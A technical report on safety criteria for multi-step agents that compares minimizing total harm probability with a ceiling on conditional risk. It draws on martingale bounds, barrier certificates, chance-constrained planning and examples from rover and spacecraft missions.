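# Minimizing Total Harm Probability Versus Keeping an Agent out of High-Risk States

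## The two criteria and the terms they use

An agent that acts over many steps, such as a planetary rover or a program that shops for its user, may cause irreversible harm at any step. There are two common standards for judging how safe such an agent is. The first uses the total harm probability, which is the probability, estimated at the start of the run, that harm ever happens. The second uses the conditional risk, which is the probability that harm is still to come, given everything that has happened so far. An overseer estimates the conditional risk at each point in the run, and the standard requires that it never rise above a fixed level, called the risk ceiling. The two standards can rank the same two courses of action in opposite orders, even though an agent that stays out of dangerous situations should seldom cause harm.

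The choice between the two criteria arises when people give a machine a long task. Planners for robots and spacecraft often cap the probability of losing the vehicle over a whole mission. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) does this for a solar-powered rover that drives into permanently dark ground near the Moon's south pole and has to get out before its battery runs down. In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward without breaking safety limits. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) notes that many real limits apply at each moment. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this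 requirement as a safety function that must stay at or below zero at every time step. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, like overseers of AI agents, have to decide whether an acceptable average is enough or whether each situation needs its own limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds any single output predicted to raise the odds of harm by a set factor or more. It sets a separate threshold for the deployment as a whole, and warns that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a larger effect.

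### States, policies, histories and beliefs

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Lamarre and colleagues describe their rover by its map cell, the time, its battery charge and the next scientific waypoint on its list. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The rover can drive to a neighbouring cell, wait, or do the scientific work at a waypoint. The same action may lead to different next states, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The rover's transitions are random because faults occur at a known average rate per kilometre and stop it for a fixed time. At an average of one fault per five kilometres,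 the rover has a probability of e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of driving one kilometre without a fault. Each step also has a reward, which measures progress on the task. The rover earns one point per waypoint.

A history is the record of a run so far: hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ). A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies how the agent chooses its action after every history it might meet. The choice may be random. For example, the rover's policy covers what it does if a fault strikes halfway along its route. Together with the transition probabilities, a policy determines the probability of every possible run, and therefore the probability of harm.

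Often the agent cannot see the state directly and must infer it from observations. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent acts on a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given its past actions and observations. After each step, the agent calculates the probability of each state its last action could have led to, multiplies it by the chance of getting the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave. One tunnel is rocky with probability 50%, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the belief that the tunnel is rocky rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 80%. A limit on expected wheel damage that the plan met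 at the start can now fail, even though only the rover's information has changed.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the model to agents that run on large language models. The state is the true condition of the world, such as the balance in the user's bank account. The action is the text the language model produces, and the observation is the text it receives, such as the code of a web page. Instead of an exact belief, the agent has an internal encoding of its recent observations and actions. This encoding may reach back as far as the language model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Some cut-off like this is hard to avoid because a full history keeps growing. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps only the most recent part of the history, at a fixed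 length, and treats it as the state.

### Harm and its probabilities

In this report, harm means an event that ends the run in failure and cannot be undone. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant that may explode when its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They mark certain states as error states, where the agent's control ends, and use a reward that measures the plant's yield but does not penalize explosions. If a designer instead added a large penalty for explosions, the agent would generally avoid them, but the designer would not know how likely an explosion still was.

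Take a run of N steps under policy π, and let T be the step at which harm happens, if it happens. The total harm probability is

R(π) = Pr(T ≤ N | π),

judged at the start. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, use the same quantity, without the limit of N steps, and call it simply the risk of the policy. The conditional risk after a history hₜ that contains no harm is

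r(hₜ) = Pr(T ≤ N | hₜ, π).

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, call this the execution risk. At the start, when the history contains only s₀, it equals the total harm probability.

Per-step risk is narrower. It counts only harm at the very next step:

q(hₜ) = Pr(T = t + 1 | hₜ, π).

The difference grows with the length of the run. A per-step risk of 1% compounds to a total risk of about 63% over a hundred steps. Some proposals for AI guardrails come close to a limit on per-step risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action when its probability of harm is too high. In the paper's interpretation for Markov decision processes, this probability is the sum, over every state the action might lead to, of the chance of reaching that state multiplied by the chance that it is harmful. The sum doesn't include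 harm ten steps later, although the framework would also allow a measure that covers later steps.

A policy respects a risk ceiling c if r(hₜ) ≤ c for every harm-free history hₜ that the policy can reach. A situation that arises once in a million runs counts as much as one that arises in every run. A situation in which r(hₜ) is above c is a high-risk state. The term "state" is slightly loose because, under partial observation, the situation is defined by the agent's history or belief.

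Conditional risk depends on the policy as well as the surroundings. Lamarre and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that loses time to a fault while crossing the dark region. A planner that accounts for further faults sends it out of the region early. A planner that ignores them sends it on to a fourth waypoint, where a second fault makes it miss its chance to recharge, and its battery is then certain to run flat. At that point the rover is still working and no harm has happened yet, but its conditional risk is 100%. The same state after the first fault therefore had a low or high conditional risk depending on what the rover would do next. Whether any policy could still keep the agent safe is a separate question. Pandya and colleagues define an agent's safe set as the states from which at least one policy avoids failure permanently.

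Geibel and Wysotzki express both criteria as a single constraint. They require the risk from state x to be at most ω for every x in some chosen set of states, and they call a policy that meets this requirement feasible. If the set contains only the starting state, the constraint caps total harm probability. If it contains every state except the error states, the constraint is a risk ceiling, slightly stricter than the one above because it also covers states the policy never visits.

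### Two routes

Suppose that an agent has to cross some country and can take either of two routes.

Route 1 has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of sudden harm. The agent gets through all ten with probability 0.99^10, so the total harm probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The conditional risk is highest at the start, when it equals this total. It falls as the agent survives each step, because fewer dangerous steps remain, reaching 4.9% after five steps and 1% before the last.

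Route 2 has a 10% chance of leading to a weak bridge, which the agent must then cross in a single step and which has a 50% chance of collapsing. The route is otherwise safe, so the total harm probability is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The conditional risk starts at 5%, then drops to zero if there is no bridge or rises to 50% if there is.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm probability | 9.6% | 5% |
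| Highest conditional risk | 9.6% | 50% |
| Highest per-step risk | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of entering a state above a 10% ceiling | 0% | 10% |

An agent that minimizes total harm probability takes Route 2. A 10% risk ceiling forbids Route 2 because the bridge is a state the agent can reach. That leaves only Route 1, which ends in harm about 96 times in a thousand runs, compared with about 50 for Route 2. Any ceiling from 9.6% up to just under 50% has the same effect. A lower ceiling excludes both routes, and a higher one allows both.

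Two features of the example produce the conflict. Harm on Route 1 comes without warning, so no run passes through a high-risk state before it, and the agent cannot turn back from the bridge on Route 2. If the agent could retreat safely from the bridge and take Route 1 instead, the policy "try Route 2, and fall back on Route 1 at a bridge" would have a total harm probability of just under 1%. Its conditional risk at the bridge would be 9.6%, which is within a 10% ceiling. Both standards would then lead to the same choice.

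### Minimizing a risk and capping it

So far the agent has had nothing to gain from either route. Most agents do have a task, and it then matters a lot whether harm is an objective or a constraint. An objective is a quantity the agent makes as small or as large as it can. A constraint is a test that a policy passes or fails, and passing by a wide margin counts no more than barely passing. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety requirement, all of which use expected reward as the objective and safety as the constraint. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during the run, and others set a limit at every step. Brázdil and colleagues likewise maximize the payoff among policies whose risk is within the cap, and minimize risk only when no policy meets it.

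Suppose Route 1 brings the larger reward and total harm probability is capped at 10%. Both routes meet the cap, so the agent takes Route 1 and accepts a 9.6% chance of harm, although Route 2 carries only 5%. An agent under a 10% risk ceiling also takes Route 1, but it does so because the ceiling excludes Route 2. If Route 2 brings the larger reward, the agent under the cap switches to Route 2, which the ceiling still excludes.

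Geibel and Wysotzki measured the trade-off on a grid of 36 cells, with error states along two edges and a 21% chance that any move goes in an unintended direction. The policy with the least risk sometimes bypassed a nearby goal for a safer one further away, and earned an average value of 0.442. The policy with the most reward earned 0.46, but the risk in two cells was above the chosen limit of 13%. Their learning algorithm starts with the least risky policy and increases the weight on reward until the risk in some cell would exceed the limit. In this experiment, it found a policy between the two.

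A fixed cap can work poorly for this purpose. Ayton and Williams imagine an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low cap, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even when the best samples are beside them, and with a high cap, it goes close to obstacles for samples only slightly better than the rest. They therefore let the permitted probability of failure rise with the mission's expected reward.

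*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) includes a Mars landing problem that shows how an agent can use up a fixed cap on risk. The probability of failure is capped at 0.1%. A safer descent fails with probability 0.016% and has a cost of 645.49 units, while a riskier one fails with probability 0.574% and has a cost of 641.02. Only the safer descent meets the cap, but a planner that chooses randomly between them can take the riskier one about 15% of the time and reach exactly 0.1%. Compared with always taking the safer descent, this lowers the expected cost by about a thousandth and raises the probability of failure sixfold. An agent that minimizes the probability of failure would never make that trade. For an agent that minimizes expected cost under the cap, it is the best policy available, because the cap works as a risk budget and leaving part of it unused has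 no value. But once the random draw has picked the riskier descent, the conditional risk is 0.574%, so a policy that exactly meets a 0.1% cap on total harm probability breaks a 0.1% risk ceiling.

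## How total harm probability and conditional risk are related

On Route 2, the agent's conditional risk starts at 5%, then rises to 50% if it learns that it has to cross the bridge and falls to zero if it learns that it doesn't. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0%). Under every policy, the average conditional risk stays the same from step to step, and most of the relations between the two criteria follow from this.

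### Conditional risk stays the same on average

Take a harm-free history hₜ. The run can continue from it in several ways, and each continuation gives a longer history hₜ₊₁. The probability of harm given hₜ is the probability of each continuation, multiplied by the probability of harm given that continuation, and summed over all of them:

r(hₜ) = Σ Pr(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, π) · r(hₜ₊₁).

Some continuations already contain harm. Since harm is irreversible, r equals 1 for these, and the sum must include them. Applying the equation again to each r(hₜ₊₁), and then to the histories after that, extends the result to any later time. The conditional risk at step t, averaged over everything that may have happened by then, equals the total harm probability R(π). This is called the tower property. Conditional risk is also a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

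On Route 1, 1% of runs end in harm at the first step and count as 100% risk. The other 99% have nine dangerous steps left and a conditional risk of 8.65%. The average is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 8.65%, or 9.56%, which is the total harm probability at the start. Excluding the harmed runs lowers the average to 8.65%. Removing runs that count as 100% can never raise an average, so the average conditional risk among the runs still going is no higher than the original total.

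Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove a version of this for controllers that recompute their plan at every step. Their "mission-wide probability of safety" is the chance that every state of the mission lies in a safe set, which is one minus the total harm probability. The remaining probability of safety, calculated partway through the mission, is one minus the conditional risk. Wang and Gros show that if a policy starts with a mission-wide probability of safety of at least S, the remaining probability averages at least S at every later step, counting failed missions as zero. The share of missions that succeed therefore approaches a value of at least S as the number of missions grows.

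However, a low average risk does not guarantee a low risk throughout a single mission. As Wang and Gros point out, a policy can meet the bound at the start and still reach a state from which the remaining probability of safety is below S. By the tower property, a history that the policy reaches with probability p and that has conditional risk r contributes p × r to the total R(π), so r is at most R(π)/p. If the total is 0.1%, a situation that arises in half of all runs has a conditional risk of at most 0.2%, but one that arises in one run in a thousand can have a conditional risk of 100%.

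A controller that replans will therefore sometimes have no acceptable plan if it requires a remaining safety probability of at least S from every state it reaches. Wang and Gros instead require each new plan to keep at least a set fraction of the old plan's safety probability from the present state. The old plan always meets this requirement, so the controller always has a plan it may use. The safety probability of the whole mission is then at least the initial probability multiplied by all the fractions. In their simulation, the initial probability was 98% and the controller replanned ten times with a fraction of 0.99, which guarantees at least 0.98 × 0.99^10, or about 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, which is well above the guarantee because the sampling method that generated the plans was very cautious.

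Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to guarantees that hold only from the starting state. When no plan from the measured state meets the constraints, some controllers plan from a previously predicted state instead. The paper compares this to a driver with a puncture who relies on having estimated before the trip that a puncture was unlikely. Its own controller always plans from the measured state and relaxes the constraints as little as possible. Wang and Gros's replanning rule also uses the measured state, but it requires only that the new plan be nearly as safe as the old one, which may be very unsafe after bad luck.

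### How often a run can reach a high-risk state

A low total does not rule out high-risk states, but it does make them rare. Consider all the runs in which conditional risk at some point reaches a level L. At least a fraction L of those runs end in harm, and all of that harm is part of the total. The probability of reaching the level, multiplied by L, therefore cannot exceed the total:

Pr(conditional risk ever reaches L) ≤ R(π) / L.

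If the total probability of harm is 0.1%, the chance of ever reaching a state with a 10% conditional risk is at most 1%. In a million runs, about 1,000 end in harm. If more than 10,000 of the million runs reached such a state, those runs alone would produce more than 1,000 cases of harm on average.

The argument uses the conditional risk at the moment a run first reaches the level L, and that moment depends on how the run unfolds. The optional stopping theorem justifies this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.440 Lecture 35* explains the theorem with an asset whose price is a martingale. Whatever rule an investor uses to decide when to sell, the expected selling price is the price paid. Here the rule is to stop when conditional risk first reaches L, or at the end of the run if it never does, so the average conditional risk at the stopping time is still R(π). The runs that reached L contribute at least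 L each, and the others contribute at least zero, which gives the bound.

The bound is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Doob's inequality for martingales gives the same result. In *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) state Ville's inequality for any quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches C is at most its expected starting value divided by C. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof that also stops at the first crossing.

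The bound does not depend on the length of the run. For any single step chosen in advance, a simpler result, Markov's inequality, limits the chance of a conditional risk of L or more to R(π)/L. Adding up that limit over 1,000 steps would make it 1,000 times weaker. Ville's inequality gives the same R(π)/L limit for the chance that the conditional risk reaches L at one or more steps in the run.

Koolen and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved in general. In the worst case, the quantity has only one chance to reach the level and drops to its minimum if it does not. Route 2 is an example, since its total of 5% divided by 50% gives 10%, which is exactly the chance of having to cross the bridge. In other cases the bound is much less informative. It allows most runs to reach a level only slightly above the total, and half of all runs to reach double the total, such as 0.2% when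 the total is 0.1%.

It also overstates the danger when harm comes without warning. On Route 1, the bound on the chance of reaching a 50% risk is about 19%, yet no run enters such a state before harm happens. Splitting the total into two parts corrects for this. Let p be the probability that a run ever enters a high-risk state, and m the average conditional risk when it first does so. Let d be the probability of harm in a run that never enters one. Then

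R(π) = p · m + d.

With the ceiling c at 10%, Route 2 has p = 10%, m = 50% and d = 0, while Route 1 has p = 0 and d = 9.6%. Since m is always above c, the chance p of entering a high-risk state is at most (R(π) − d)/c.

### How a risk ceiling limits the total

A risk ceiling applies from the first step, when conditional risk and total harm probability are equal. A policy that respects a 10% ceiling therefore has a total harm probability of at most 10%, however long the run. But a policy with a total of at most 10% can still exceed the ceiling later in the run, as Route 2 shows.

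A ceiling can be much stricter than this. Suppose every run that ends in harm first passes through a state above the ceiling. Then d is zero. A policy that respects the ceiling never enters such a state, so p is also zero, and the total harm probability must be zero. Under this assumption, a 90% ceiling rules out harm as completely as a 1% ceiling. But if every available policy carries some chance of harm, no policy can respect the ceiling.

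This happens when danger builds up gradually. For example, small random disturbances might push a vehicle towards or away from a cliff edge, changing its conditional risk only slightly at each step. Before the vehicle goes over, its conditional risk has to pass 10%, then 50%, then 90%, so any policy with some chance of harm breaks all three ceilings. The bound from Ville's inequality also becomes almost exact, because m is barely above the level. If the total harm probability is 0.1%, close to 1% of runs reach a 10% risk and close to 0.2% reach a 50% risk.

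Sudden harm has the opposite effect. On Route 1, the agent's conditional risk only falls until harm happens, so a 10% ceiling only requires a total harm probability of at most 10%. The same ceiling can therefore be impossible to meet when danger builds slowly, yet allow nearly one run in ten to end in harm when the harm is sudden.

### An agent that only minimizes the total

An agent whose only aim is to minimize its total harm probability would still be careful once it was in a high-risk state, even if such states are rare and contribute little to the total.

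A policy that minimizes total harm probability also minimizes conditional risk at every history it can reach. Suppose a policy π has the lowest possible total and reaches a history h with probability p > 0, and that another continuation from h has a lower conditional risk. A policy that copies π but switches to the safer continuation after h would have a total lower than π's by p times the difference in conditional risk. But π already has the lowest possible total, so no safer continuation can exist. For example, if the bridge on Route 2 also had a rope crossing with a 30% risk, the agent would use the rope, and its total would fall from 5% to 3%.

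The argument requires the agent to use the same probabilities throughout, updating them only for what has happened. The resulting plan is time-consistent, meaning that if it was best at the start, it is still best when the agent reconsiders it later.

Planners use the same fact to compute such policies. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, calculate the remaining probability of safety backwards from the last step, where it is one in every safe state and zero elsewhere. In each earlier state, it is the average of the values one step later. An agent concerned only with safety gets the best policy for the whole run by choosing the action with the highest average in each state. The paper shows that this step-by-step planning still works when the agent also has costs to minimize, provided the objective is linear in the probability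 of safety, for example when it includes a fixed penalty times the probability of failure.

A cap on total harm probability is not linear, because every total below the cap is equally acceptable. An agent that minimizes cost under such a cap may deliberately choose a riskier continuation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first costs nothing and always fails, and the second costs one unit and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time, so it accepts certain failure in half of all runs.

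An agent that purely minimizes total harm probability never does this. If its conditional risk is above the ceiling, no other way of continuing would bring it below. Pure minimization and a risk ceiling therefore disagree only about which states the agent may risk entering. Once the agent is at the bridge on Route 2, replacing it with a more cautious agent with the same information and options would not reduce the risk.

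### Limits on each step

A risk ceiling limits the total probability of harm however long the run is, but a cap on per-step risk does not. With a per-step cap of 0.1%, the total can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, over 1,000 steps, and more than 99% over 5,000.

If an agent's risk at each step is known in advance, its probability of avoiding harm throughout the run is the product of its probabilities of avoiding harm at each step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learning agent that tries to maximize a product of this kind and can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, the agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking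 less and less often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual standard for learning is too weak for catastrophes. Under that standard, an algorithm succeeds if its average loss per step goes to zero, even if its total loss keeps growing. But a self-driving car that crashes cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards. The paper therefore requires the shortfall over the whole run to go to zero as runs get longer.

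By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Capping the probability of harm at 0.01% per step is therefore enough to keep the total over 1,000 steps to at most 10%.

Wang and Gros apply this inequality to "stage-wise" constraints, which are common in control engineering. A stage-wise constraint limits the probability, judged at the start, that the state at a given step is unsafe. To guarantee a mission-wide probability of safety S over N steps in this way, the required probability at each step is

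(N − 1)/N + S/N.

A 90% chance of a safe mission corresponds to a 99.99% chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps, or 99.999% at each of 10,000. On a long mission, the designer therefore demands near certainty at every step, even if the acceptable risk for the whole mission is quite large. For this reason, Wang and Gros prefer to constrain the risk of the whole mission directly.

Part of this strictness comes from counting a single violation again at every step it lasts. Suppose that in one mission out of a thousand, a gust pushes an aircraft out of its permitted corridor from step 201 to step 300. The probability of a violation is 0.1% at each of those 100 steps, so the sum is 10%, although only 0.1% of missions have any violation. An irreversible harm that ends the run can't be counted more than once. For such harm, the highest uniform cap on per-step risk that guarantees a total of at most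 10% over 1,000 steps is 0.0105%, only slightly above the figure from Boole's inequality.

Even this cap is strict because it is the same at every step. If all the danger in a run lies in a single step with a 5% risk, the total risk is only 5%, but the risk at that step is nearly 500 times the cap. Some planners avoid this problem by dividing a risk budget unevenly between steps, an approach called risk allocation.

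A uniform cap on risk can rule out the safer choice. For example, suppose a patient has a disease that carries a 2% risk of death each year. Surgery carries an immediate 5% risk of death but reduces the yearly risk to 0.2% afterwards. A rule that no year may carry more than a 3% risk forbids the surgery and allows the patient to go untreated. Over 20 years, the risk of death is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, without surgery and 1 − 0.95 × 0.998^20, or about 9%, with it. The cumulative risk with surgery is higher after two years (5.4% against 4.0%) but lower after three (5.6% against 5.9%).

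A ceiling on conditional risk prevents this mistake because conditional risk covers the time through the end of the run, not just the next year. Over the 20 years, the untreated patient's conditional risk starts at 33%, while that of the patient who chooses surgery starts at 9% and falls to about 4% once the operation has succeeded. A 10% ceiling would allow only the surgery, as would a 10% cap on total harm probability.

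### Barrier certificates

Looking that far ahead can be hard in practice. In *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, Chen, Li and Yin (2025) describe an exact backward calculation of the probability of becoming unsafe from every state, but note that it is generally intractable when the state has many dimensions. Engineers therefore often look for a stochastic barrier certificate, a function that they can check one step at a time and that still puts an upper bound on the total harm probability.

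The function, B, assigns a number to every state. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, give the standard conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most α in every state where the run can start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most β higher than its present value.

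If all four conditions hold, the total harm probability over H steps is at most α + βH.

The proof compares B with the conditional risk, working backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, the conditional risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, so it is at most B everywhere. Suppose that with k − 1 steps left it is at most B + (k − 1)β everywhere. With k steps left, the conditional risk in a safe state is the average of its possible values one step later. That average is at most the expected next value of B plus (k − 1)β, which is at most B + kβ by the fourth condition. At the start, B is at most α and H steps remain, which gives the bound. When β is zero, B never rises on average, and Ville's inequality gives the result directly. The first barrier functions for random systems relied on that inequality, according to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods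 for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Route 1 has a simple certificate. Let B be 0 before harm and 1 after it. Then α is 0 and β is 1%, so the bound over ten steps is 10%, the same as from Boole's inequality. A better certificate sets B to 1 − 0.99ⁿ before harm, where n is the number of steps left. This is the conditional risk, which doesn't rise on average, so β is zero and the bound is the exact total of 9.6%. In general, a certificate replaces the true conditional risk with an overestimate that is easier to find and check. Mazouz and colleagues use a separate function for each number of remaining steps and get tighter bounds than with a single function for the whole run.

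The overestimate matters most in long runs. If α is 1% and β is 0.01%, the bound is 6% after 500 steps, but after 10,000 steps it is above 100% and useless. For runs with no time limit, β has to be zero, and then a useful certificate may not exist. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system that has to stay within a bounded region despite random disturbances of unlimited size. Such a system is certain to leave the region eventually, so no certificate can give a bound below 100%.

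Failure to find a certificate usually doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies systems that must reach a target without first becoming unsafe. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a certificate exists whenever such a system meets the required probability from every state in a given starting set, though an engineer still has to find the certificate.

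A certificate can also help verify a risk ceiling. With k steps left, the conditional risk in each state is at most B + kβ. If this bound is no higher than c in every state the policy can reach, the policy respects a ceiling of c. If the bound exceeds c in a reachable state, that state may be high-risk, or B may be too large there.

All of this assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. For reinforcement learning policies, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates certificates from sampled runs and attaches a confidence level to the result. It assumes that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment, although it lists differences between the two among the obstacles to safety. The stated confidence no longer applies if deployment brings situations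 that training rarely or never produced.

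## What a limit on total harm probability permits

Most planners do not minimize total harm probability. They maximize reward and put a cap on it. The standard model for this is the chance-constrained Markov decision process, in which the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies with

R(π) ≤ D,

where D is the largest total harm probability that the designer will accept. People without training in probability can understand such a cap, and engineers have used it for real decisions. Before NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators chose course corrections subject to a minimum probability of a successful landing. According to *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, the minimum was 91% for the rover Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so the caps on failure were 9% and 4%.

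A limit on total harm probability applies to an average over everything that might happen. A planner can meet it by being very safe in likely situations and accepting guaranteed harm in unlikely ones, and it will do so whenever that brings more reward.

### From a probability to an expected cost

To use standard methods, planners rewrite the cap as a limit on an expected cost. A step costs 1 if the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. Since failure ends the run, the total cost of a run is 1 if harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals R(π). If runs can continue after a failure, the planner adds a flag to the state to record whether any failure has happened yet. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) use this device in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* for limits that must hold at every step.

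The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which maximizes one expected sum while limiting another. When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve it, but the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. Ayton and Williams note that computing such a randomized policy takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the best policy that never randomizes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

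Another common method adds a risk penalty, λ × R(π), to the cost the planner minimizes, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The planner solves this problem without a cap, then raises λ if the resulting policy is too risky or lowers it if the policy is safer than necessary, and solves again. *Mixed Strategy* illustrates a problem with this method using two paths and a 1% cap on failure. Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and path B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. With the penalty, A costs 20 + 0.005λ and B costs 10 + 0.015λ. The planner takes B when λ is below 1,000, which breaks the cap, and A when λ is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000 the two are equally good, and choosing between them with a coin flip has an expected cost of 15, excluding the penalty, and fails exactly 1% of the time.

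A planner that isn't allowed to randomize can miss its best option if it limits harm only by penalizing the probability of harm. Ayton and Williams give an example with three actions and a cap that rises with reward. With any penalty below 125, the planner chooses an action that breaks the cap, and with any penalty above 125, it chooses the safest action. No penalty makes it choose the third action, which is the best of those the cap allows.

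### Risk allocation

It is difficult even to calculate the probability that a vehicle moving through continuous space will collide with something along its path. Planners therefore often use Boole's inequality to replace the cap on the whole run with separate limits on each step and obstacle that add up to D. Early versions made all these limits equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) instead lets the planner choose them, an approach Ono and Williams had introduced in 2008 as risk allocation.

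Suppose a flight has ten steps and a 1% cap on total risk, and one step goes through a narrow gap with a risk of at least 0.5%. Equal limits of 0.1% per step rule out the gap. With risk allocation, the planner can give 0.5% to the gap and about 0.055% to each of the other nine steps, where the vehicle has room to keep its distance from obstacles. The planner optimizes the path and the division of risk together. This problem is convex when there are no obstacles and the schedule is fixed, so standard software can solve it efficiently. With obstacles, the planner has to search through the ways of passing each one.

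Ono and colleagues had small personal aircraft in mind. A passenger might ask to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, stay over a scenic area for five to ten minutes on the way, and avoid a storm whose future position is uncertain. The passenger sets the acceptable risk, and the planner decides how much of it to allow on each part of the route. Each of these limits is still a probability judged at the start, so together they keep the total within the cap but don't limit the conditional risk after bad luck.

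### The Vulcan planner

Large problems are hard because the cap ties every part of a policy together. Whether the agent may take a risky action in one situation depends on how much risk the policy takes in all the others. Vulcan, Ayton and Williams's planner, removes this dependence by testing each complete harm-free history separately. It multiplies the chances of surviving each action in the history to get a number S, and requires that

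(1 − S)/S ≤ D.

Ayton and Williams prove that the average of (1 − S)/S over all runs, counting failed runs as zero, equals the total harm probability. So if every history passes the test, the total is at most D. The planner can reject an action as soon as it finds that the action leads to a history that fails the test, without needing the rest of the policy. This lets it use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences of actions instead of listing every possible one.

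The test is stricter than the cap. On Route 1, S is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so (1 − S)/S is 10.6%. Vulcan would reject the route under a 10% cap, although its total harm probability is only 9.6%. On Route 2, a run that survives the bridge has S = 0.5, so (1 − S)/S is 100% and Vulcan would reject the route under any cap below that. When D is a fixed number and no action is certain to fail, every policy that passes the test also stays within a risk ceiling of D, because the same theorem applies from any point in a run onwards and the risk in the rest of a history is never greater than the risk in the whole history. Ayton and Williams designed the test for speed, but it also stops the planner from concentrating risk in unlikely situations.

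The speed tests used a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between three machines with uncertain payouts, each with a 0.05% to 0.15% risk per play of ending the game. With six plays, a version of Vulcan that searches every history was 600 times faster than an exact method for policies that do not randomize. It was also more than 50 times faster than linear programming in the case most favourable to the latter. With ten plays, the sampling version was 11.3 times faster than RAO\*, a search method guided by estimates of future reward and risk (310 seconds compared with 3,516), and its average reward was 1.2% below the best possible. On games of up to seven plays, however, RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan.

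The loss of reward may not be as small in other problems. Every machine in the game had a similar, low risk, so a policy could gain little by taking much more risk in some situations than in others. When the best policy depends on doing so, as on Route 2, the test reduces reward more.

### Certain harm in unlikely situations

Suppose an agent's total probability of causing harm is capped at 5%. In 95% of runs, it earns 10 units of reward without risk. In the other 5%, a fault occurs, and the agent can either shut down safely and earn nothing or keep working, which earns 2 units but is certain to cause harm.

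If the agent always shuts down after a fault, its expected reward is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. If it always keeps working, its expected reward is 9.6 and its total harm probability is exactly 5%, so the best policy under the cap is to keep working. This would be true even if the extra reward were only a thousandth of a unit, because the objective gives no credit for staying below the cap. An agent that minimized total harm probability would shut down instead.

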